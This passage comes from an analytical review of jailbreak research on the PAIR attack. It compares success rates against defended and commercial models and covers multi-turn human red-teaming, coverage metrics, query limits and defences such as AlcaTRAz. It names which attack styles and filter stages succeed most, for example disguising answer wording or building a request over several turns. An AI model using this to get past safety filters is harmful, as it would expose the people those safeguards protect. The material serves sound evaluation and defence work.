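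PAIR's adaptive success rate (10 in 100) is about twice its static rate (4 in 82), but the two tests used different judges and prompts, and the difference could easily be chance. Yin and colleagues did not report an adaptive test without the defence, so the share of otherwise successful adaptive attacks that it blocks is unknown. They also did not test other defences adaptively. In the static test, a simple instruction to put safety before helpfulness let through three of the 82 PAIR prompts, one fewer than DoubtProbe, though it refused more harmless requests.

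### How attempts add up

A defence that stops 95% of individual attempts can still fail on nearly every request. If each attempt succeeds independently 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.95^90, or 99%.

| Chance per attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 90 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 60% | almost 100% |
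| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 9% | 63% |

However, PAIR's attempts are not independent, because they come from the same attacker model and use only three styles of persuasion. In Chao and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, role-play alone found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks, so the other two styles added few more.

Requests also differ in difficulty. An average success rate of 5% per attempt could mean that every attempt has a 5% chance, in which case at least one of 90 attempts would almost always succeed. It could also mean that one request in 20 always works and the other 19 never do, in which case even a thousand attempts per request would leave the success rate at 5%. Refinement can instead make repeated attempts more effective, because a useful reply can make the next attempt more likely to succeed.

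The published query counts suggest that PAIR's chance of success varies greatly between requests. If every attempt on GPT-4 had the same chance of success, a 48% success rate within 90 queries would imply that successful attacks took about 41 queries on average. Chao and colleagues report 23.7. For Vicuna, the same calculation gives 31, and they report 10. PAIR tends to succeed early on the requests it can get through, while many others still fail after the whole query budget. Treating attempts as independent therefore probably overstates how often PAIR would succeed if it made many more.

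### A stronger attacker model

The attacker model in the DoubtProbe test was Vicuna-13B, which is much smaller and older than the 72-billion-parameter model it attacked. Yin and colleagues used GPT-4o to help write the prompts for the other two adaptive attacks in the paper. One of these, a version of AutoDAN, succeeded on 22% of requests, compared with PAIR's 10%. The attack method or the stronger helper model could explain the difference.

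When Chao and colleagues attacked undefended Vicuna, using Mixtral instead of Vicuna as the attacker raised the success rate by only ten points but cut the average number of queries per success from 20 to 10. A success rate close to 100% has little room to rise, so it hides much of the benefit of a better attacker.

The benefit of a better attacker model could be much more visible against a strong defence. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts succeed about 10% of the time. Doubling the chance per attempt to 0.2% raises this to 18%. DoubtProbe's 10% is therefore probably lower than the rate PAIR would reach with a better attacker model.

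A model needs more than general ability to be a good attacker. GPT-3.5 was the least effective of the three attackers that Chao and colleagues compared, needing an average of 28.6 queries per success. They point to its safety training and to formatting as reasons, since it was easier to get prompts in the required form from open models.

### Query limits, bans and cost

A service can limit how many attempts an attacker gets. With a 5% chance per attempt, a limit of 10 queries lowers the chance of success from 99% to 40%. A ban has a similar effect but takes hold at an unpredictable point. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, triggers a ban with probability b, and otherwise lets the attacker continue. Then

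chance of success before a ban = p ÷ (p + b)

For p = 5% and b = 20%, the chance is 20%. An attacker with ten accounts would still succeed at least once 89% of the time, unless the service linked the accounts. Neither measure limits attempts against other models, where an attacker can look for prompts that also work on the protected one.

Adaptive attacks stronger than PAIR have defeated many published defences, and some have also defeated systems with several layers of filters. Defenders reply that a breakable safeguard can still be useful, because each extra attempt costs the attacker money and gives the provider another chance to detect the attack.

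The argument that a defence helps by making attacks more expensive is weak for PAIR. A successful attack on Vicuna cost 2.6 cents on average, so a defence that multiplied the cost by 100 would raise it only to $2.60. Wang and colleagues allow an attacker $2,000 worth of queries in their definition of a secure system. At Vicuna's prices, that would pay for about 770,000 queries, though commercial models can cost much more.

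The argument about detection is stronger, because a service can look for patterns across many requests. Suppose a filter flags 95% of attack attempts and 1% of harmless requests. A full run of 90 PAIR attempts would produce about 86 flags, while 90 requests from an ordinary user would produce about one. The service could therefore tell attackers from ordinary users far more reliably than it could classify a single prompt. But false alarms tend to fall on the same people, such as crime novelists and security researchers, so a ban based on the number of flags would exclude some of them too. The adaptive tests of PAIR described here gave the attacker a fixed number of attempts and did not simulate bans, so they do not show how much protection detection would add.

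## How much of the attack surface the tests cover

A good score against PAIR is evidence that a defence stops the PAIR prompts used in the test, but weaker evidence that it stops PAIR with other settings, and weaker still that it stops attacks that work differently. On Mistral-7B, the best single setting of PAIR succeeded on 69% of requests, and three settings together succeeded on 88%. On Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training, PAIR succeeded on 6% of requests, but skilled people talking to the same model over several turns succeeded on 75%.

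### Three meanings of coverage

A claim that a test or a defence "covers" an attack can mean any of the following:

- Prompt coverage: the share of known PAIR prompts that a defence blocks.
- Setting coverage: the share of PAIR's possible settings that a test includes, such as persuasion styles, numbers of rounds and attacker models.
- Method coverage: the share of all jailbreak methods that a test represents.

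Erase-and-Check stopped nearly all the saved PAIR prompts in the JailbreakBench test, but those prompts came from one configuration of PAIR with one attacker model. Some other attack methods got past it more often than PAIR did.

Prompt coverage is easy to calculate because researchers can count the saved prompts. Setting and method coverage can only be measured against a chosen list, because anyone can give PAIR a new attacker model and nobody has a complete list of jailbreak methods.

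In one such list, *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 34 published attacks into seven classes. PAIR belongs to a class of six attacks that rely mainly on a language model to write the prompts. Attacks in the other classes use the target's internal signals, make small edits to the text, spread the request over several turns, exploit a particular model's weaknesses, follow strategies designed by people, or mutate ready-made templates. A test that uses only PAIR therefore covers one class in seven. This fraction doesn't measure risk, because some classes are much easier to use than others.

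### Union coverage and the Variant Sensitivity Measure

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes two measures of how an attack's success varies with its settings. Union coverage counts a request if any tested setting gets it through:

union coverage = requests that at least one tested setting gets through ÷ all requests tested

The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best setting with the average one:

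VSM = (best success rate − mean success rate) ÷ best success rate

A VSM of 0 means all settings work equally well, and a value close to 1 means the best result is far from typical.

To apply these measures to PAIR, the paper combined each of PAIR's three persuasion styles with one, two or three rounds of refinement, giving nine settings. Each setting used one conversation per request, with Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker model. The 100 requests came from HarmBench, whose classifier judged the answers.

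| Persuasion style | Mistral-7B, 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | Qwen3-0.6B, 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19% | 42% | 53% | 28% | 53% | 61% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% | 31% | 56% | 64% |
| Endorsement by an authority | 24% | 47% | 69% | 35% | 61% | 75% |
| At least one of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% | 66% | 88% | 93% |

On Mistral, the best setting got 69 of the 100 requests through, while 88 got through with at least one style. Testing only the best setting would therefore have missed 19 vulnerable requests. The mean success rate over all nine settings is 39.7%, so the VSM is (69 − 39.7) ÷ 69 = 0.425. On Qwen, the mean is 51.6% and the VSM is 0.312.

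The paper presents 88% and 93% as the coverage of all nine tested settings, but its table gives them for the three styles at three rounds. The two descriptions agree if a three-round run includes the shorter runs, because a first-round success then counts at every depth. If the researchers ran each depth separately, the combined coverage of all nine settings could be higher.

### What the extra coverage means

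The paper argues that the best success rate doesn't fully describe what an attacker can do, because an attacker can try several settings, and the best rate doesn't show how many additional requests the other settings would get through. Readers can't work out that number from most papers, even those that report several settings, because the papers don't publish which requests each setting succeeded on.

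This is a sound argument for publishing more detail, but it applies less to PAIR's usual configuration. Chao and colleagues spread the three styles over 30 parallel conversations, so their 88% on Vicuna counts a success with any of the styles. A test that runs PAIR in full should therefore not have the 19-point gap found on Mistral. The criticism applies mainly to tests that use one style, and to settings that even a full run keeps fixed, such as the attacker model.

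Some of the gap may also come from making more attempts. If the three styles succeeded independently on Mistral, one round of each would succeed on 49% of requests, and three rounds of each on 93%. The measured figures are 48% and 88%. The styles therefore succeed on the same requests about as often as chance would predict, or slightly more often, which gives no sign that each specialises in different requests. Running the best style three times with fresh sampling might have produced a similar gain, but the paper did not include that comparison.

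Refining one style of attack worked at least as well as trying all three styles for the same number of queries. On Mistral, one round of each style took three queries and succeeded on 48% of requests, while three rounds of a single style took at most three queries and succeeded on 53% to 69%. On Qwen, the two approaches did about equally well. Chao and colleagues found most of their jailbreaks on the first or second query, but they used a stronger attacker model, which may have needed less refinement.

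The VSM depends even more on the choice of settings. Counting only the three-round settings on Mistral raises the mean to 59% and lowers the VSM from 0.425 to 0.145. Most of the original value comes from including shorter runs, though an attacker has little reason to stop after one failed attempt. Union coverage can only rise as researchers add settings, and each added setting gives the judge another chance to make a false positive. Neither measure can be compared between papers that tested different settings.

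*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* is a position paper, and its PAIR experiments cover only two small models without added defences. It found a larger relative gap between the best single setting and all settings combined for bijection learning than for PAIR. Bijection learning teaches the target an invented code and then sends the request in that code. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best of 36 settings succeeded on 17% of requests, but at least one setting succeeded on 43%. A low success rate for the best setting can therefore greatly understate how many requests are vulnerable.

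### Union coverage with a defence in place

A defence can reduce union coverage by much less than it reduces the success rate of each setting. Suppose a defence halved the success rate of each three-round style on Mistral, to 26.5%, 27.5% and 34.5%. If the styles succeeded independently, union coverage would fall from 93% to 65%. The defence's blocked share would be 50% in each separate test but only 30% against an attacker who tried all three styles.

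Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, measured the share of requests for which at least one of six attack methods succeeded against defended models, but they did not vary PAIR's settings. They tested four versions of Llama-3-8B on 240 HarmBench requests. Three were trained to resist jailbreaks through circuit breakers, latent adversarial training or DERTA, which trains a model to refuse later in an answer as well as at the start. The fourth, Cygnet, builds on circuit breakers. The table also includes their results for human testers.

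| Defence | PAIR | Best of six automated attacks | Any of the six | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 29.6% | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

The automated results for Cygnet come from its developers' own tests, so they are not directly comparable with the rest.

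PAIR was the most successful automated attack against circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, but it missed a substantial share of the requests that other automated attacks got through. Against circuit breakers, PAIR succeeded on 13 of the 20 requests that at least one automated attack got through. The equivalent figures were 14 of 24 for latent adversarial training and 71 of 164 for DERTA. A low PAIR success rate therefore understated how many requests were vulnerable, even to automated attacks alone.

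### Human testers over several turns

The human testers were experienced professionals, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. They used an ordinary chat interface, with no access to the model's internals. Each had 30 minutes per request and could take as many turns as they liked. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started afresh, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. A reviewer and then a GPT-4o classifier had to confirm each jailbreak.

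PAIR works in rounds, but each prompt goes to the target in a new conversation, so PAIR cannot build up to a harmful request through a series of steps that each look harmless. Nearly 92% of the successful human jailbreaks on HarmBench took more than one turn.

Li and colleagues summarise their results as human attackers succeeding more than 70% of the time against defences that hold automated attacks to single-digit success rates. This summary fits latent adversarial training and Cygnet. Circuit breakers also held each automated attack to single digits, but humans succeeded only 51.7% of the time. Humans succeeded more often against DERTA, but it was already weak against automated attacks.

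PAIR was also a poor guide to which defence would best withstand these human testers. Its success rates against circuit breakers and latent adversarial training differed by one request out of 240, while the human testers' rates differed by almost 24 percentage points. Cygnet had the best automated results of the four, but people jailbroke it more often than they jailbroke the model with circuit breakers alone.

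The comparison does not isolate the effect of using several turns. The human attackers also had more time, more varied tactics and a choice of sampling settings, and they cost far more than an automated attack. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the figures one-to-one. They also tested the models without guard classifiers, so the human attackers' success rates do not apply to a system that screens prompts and answers.

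Automated attacks have since reproduced some of this advantage. The multi-turn attack that succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against circuit breakers in 2025 came close to the human rate, although the two tests differed. Morpheus, another automated multi-turn attack, did better than PAIR on most models in a large 2025 benchmark.

### PAIR beside other attacks on newer models

That benchmark comes from *TeleAI-Safety* by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who collected 19 attacks, 29 defences and 19 judges. Their test set has 342 harmful requests in 12 categories. They ran 15 of the attacks on nine commercial models and all 19 on five open ones, with no defence beyond whatever each model or service already included.

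| Target model | PAIR | Morpheus | Average of all attacks | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14% | 51% | 28% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 88% | 36% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 88% | 38% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 69% | 37% | 69% |
| OpenAI o1 | 52% | 73% | 21% | 73% |
| Grok-3 | 38% | 80% | 42% | 80% |
| Grok-3-mini | 45% | 76% | 38% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 40% | 11% | 40% |
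| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 57% | 38% | 87% |
| Vicuna-7B | 74% | 77% | 51% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 54% | 31% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 57% | 50% | 72% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 12% | 51% | 37% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58% | 58% | 39% | 73% |

PAIR still worked on many of these models, with success rates of 38% to 61% on seven of the nine commercial ones, but it was not the most successful attack on any of the 14. The gap was widest on models where PAIR did badly. On GPT-5, PAIR succeeded on 14% of requests, while an attack that puts requests in code succeeded on 61%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PAIR succeeded on 1% and Morpheus on 40%. Chen and colleagues developed Morpheus themselves, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence of its advantage.

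A ranking based on PAIR can also contradict one based on many attacks. GPT-5 looks much safer than o1 when tested with PAIR, which succeeded 14% of the time on GPT-5 and 52% on o1. But averaged over all the attacks, the success rate was higher on GPT-5 (28%) than on o1 (21%).

Some of the variation may come from the test itself. TAP is closely related to PAIR, but it succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-5, compared with PAIR's 14%, and on 10% of requests to o1, compared with PAIR's 52%. The attacks work in only slightly different ways, so such large gaps in opposite directions are hard to explain. The judges' verdicts also differed more on PAIR than on any other attack. When each of eight general-purpose language models judged the same PAIR answers from undefended Vicuna, the success rates were 96% to 98%, but with a fine-tuned classifier the rate was 29%. The 74% in the table appears to be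 an average over all 19 judges.

Chen and colleagues also tested many attacks against many defences on Vicuna-7B. RA-LLM, which deletes random parts of the prompt and checks whether the model then refuses, did well against several attacks, as did showing the model examples of refusals. Paraphrasing was much less effective. Some attacks got around particular defences, so the best defence against one attack was not always a good choice against another.

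Larger benchmarks cover more methods, but they do not necessarily test more settings of each method. *TeleAI-Safety* describes another benchmark, PandaGuard, as covering 19 attacks, 12 defences and 49 models. Testing every combination would require 11,172 experiments with one setting per attack and about 100,000 with nine, so researchers have a practical reason to choose between many methods and many settings.

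### AlcaTRAz

A defence from September 2026 shows why the number of attacks in a test can also mislead. Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, tested it with 22 attacks on 33 open models. Like SmoothLLM, AlcaTRAz disturbs the characters of the prompt, but it learns where to do so and sends only one altered copy:

1. Start with 50 random sets of rules. Each rule names a relative position in the prompt and some punctuation to insert there.
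2. Apply every set to 230 training prompts, and have a judge score the target's answers from 0 for no help to 10 for full compliance.
3. Recombine and randomly change the most successful sets, and repeat for 105 generations.
4. Apply the best set of rules to every incoming prompt, whichever model is being protected.

The search rewards low scores on attacks and penalises added length. It does not measure what happens to harmless requests, so Reš and colleagues checked that afterwards with 1,120 everyday questions, for which a high score means a helpful answer.

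| Defence | Average score on attacks | Attack answers scoring 8–10 | Attack answers scoring 0–2 | Average score on everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 6.1% | 8.62 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 50.1% | 8.35 |
| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 52.7% | 40.2% | 8.28 |
| Goal Prioritization, a safety reminder | 5.98 | 54.8% | 31.9% | 5.70 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 6.0% | 93.3% | 1.10 |

The figures for attacks cover 23 conditions, made up of 22 attacks and the plain harmful requests. AlcaTRAz reduced the share of answers in the most harmful band by 46%, but more than a quarter of answers remained there. It reduced helpfulness only slightly. The median score for an attack based on citations to authority fell from 9 to 3, so learned punctuation can disrupt at least one kind of readable persuasion. The median for an attack that searches for a suffix at random was still 8 with the defence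 in place.

The comparison with Llama Guard is doubtful. Llama Guard's average score was slightly lower on everyday questions than on attacks, so it blocked nearly everything. But in Xin and colleagues' test, it flagged only 6% of deliberately difficult harmless requests. Reš and colleagues acknowledge that their result may depend on their thresholds and implementation.

AlcaTRAz was trained and tested on the same 22 attack methods. Its 230 training prompts consist of ten requests, each in plain form and in 22 attack versions, and the final test used different requests. The test therefore measures whether the rules work on new requests, but not whether they work against new attack methods. The same model also judged the answers in both training and the final test, so the rules may be partly fitted to that model's judgments.

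Reš and colleagues give no separate figure for PAIR in their text. It is unclear whether PAIR is one of the 22 attacks, because they cite Zeng and colleagues' persuasion attack as its source. All the attacks were fixed, so the results don't show how well PAIR would do if it could adapt to the inserted punctuation.

### Which stages of a defence PAIR tests

*Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) divides a system's defences into four checkpoints, because a list of attack methods does not show which part of the system each one tests. Two checkpoints examine the prompt and two examine the answer. In each pair, one looks for harmful wording and the other assesses purpose or consequences.

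They wrote 13 kinds of altered prompt, each aimed at one checkpoint, and applied them to 81 harmful requests. They then sent each prompt once to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge rated each answer from 0 for a full refusal to 3 for full compliance. The ordinary success rate counts only a 3, while the weighted rate gives partial credit:

weighted success rate = average rating ÷ 3

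Each entry gives the ordinary success rate, followed by the weighted one.

| Checkpoint under attack | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 2% / 7% | 2% / 7% | 11% / 21% |
| Wording of the prompt | 3% / 10% | 3% / 8% | 12% / 22% |
| Purpose of the prompt | 7% / 62% | 3% / 45% | 33% / 72% |
| Wording of the answer | 61% / 87% | 24% / 51% | 34% / 78% |
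| Consequences of the answer | 47% / 82% | 39% / 80% | 33% / 78% |

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju did not test PAIR or assign it to a checkpoint, but its reliance on persuasion suggests that it mainly tests whether a system recognises the purpose of a prompt. It would then do little to test the check on wording, which held up well on all three models anyway.

PAIR only partly tests the filters that check a model's answers. A strong prompt filter can hide a weak answer filter by blocking attacks before the model answers, so testing the answer filter separately would require turning the prompt filter off. When the model does answer, PAIR's judge may also miss a disguised harmful answer that gets past the filter. PAIR therefore tends to test answer filters with openly harmful text, the easiest kind to catch.

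The results for GPT-5 suggest that this omission could matter. GPT-5 fully complied with 7% of prompts that only disguised their purpose, and with 61% of prompts that also changed the wording of the answer. PAIR would probably do better than 7%, since it can revise its prompts and these attacks had a single attempt. On Gemini, the two rates were almost the same, so the untested stages are not equally weak on every model.

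These figures do not measure four separate filters, because the prompts aimed at the answer also disguised their purpose, and their success reflects both changes. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju call the checkpoints a useful abstraction, because safety training affects a model's behaviour at every stage. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the targets, but it agreed with a manual check on 91 of 100 answers. Some of the answers it counted as harmful were presented as advice on detecting crime, and a stricter judge might have treated part of that advice as legitimate. The framework considers only single prompts, so it leaves out the multi-turn conversations in which the human testers did best.
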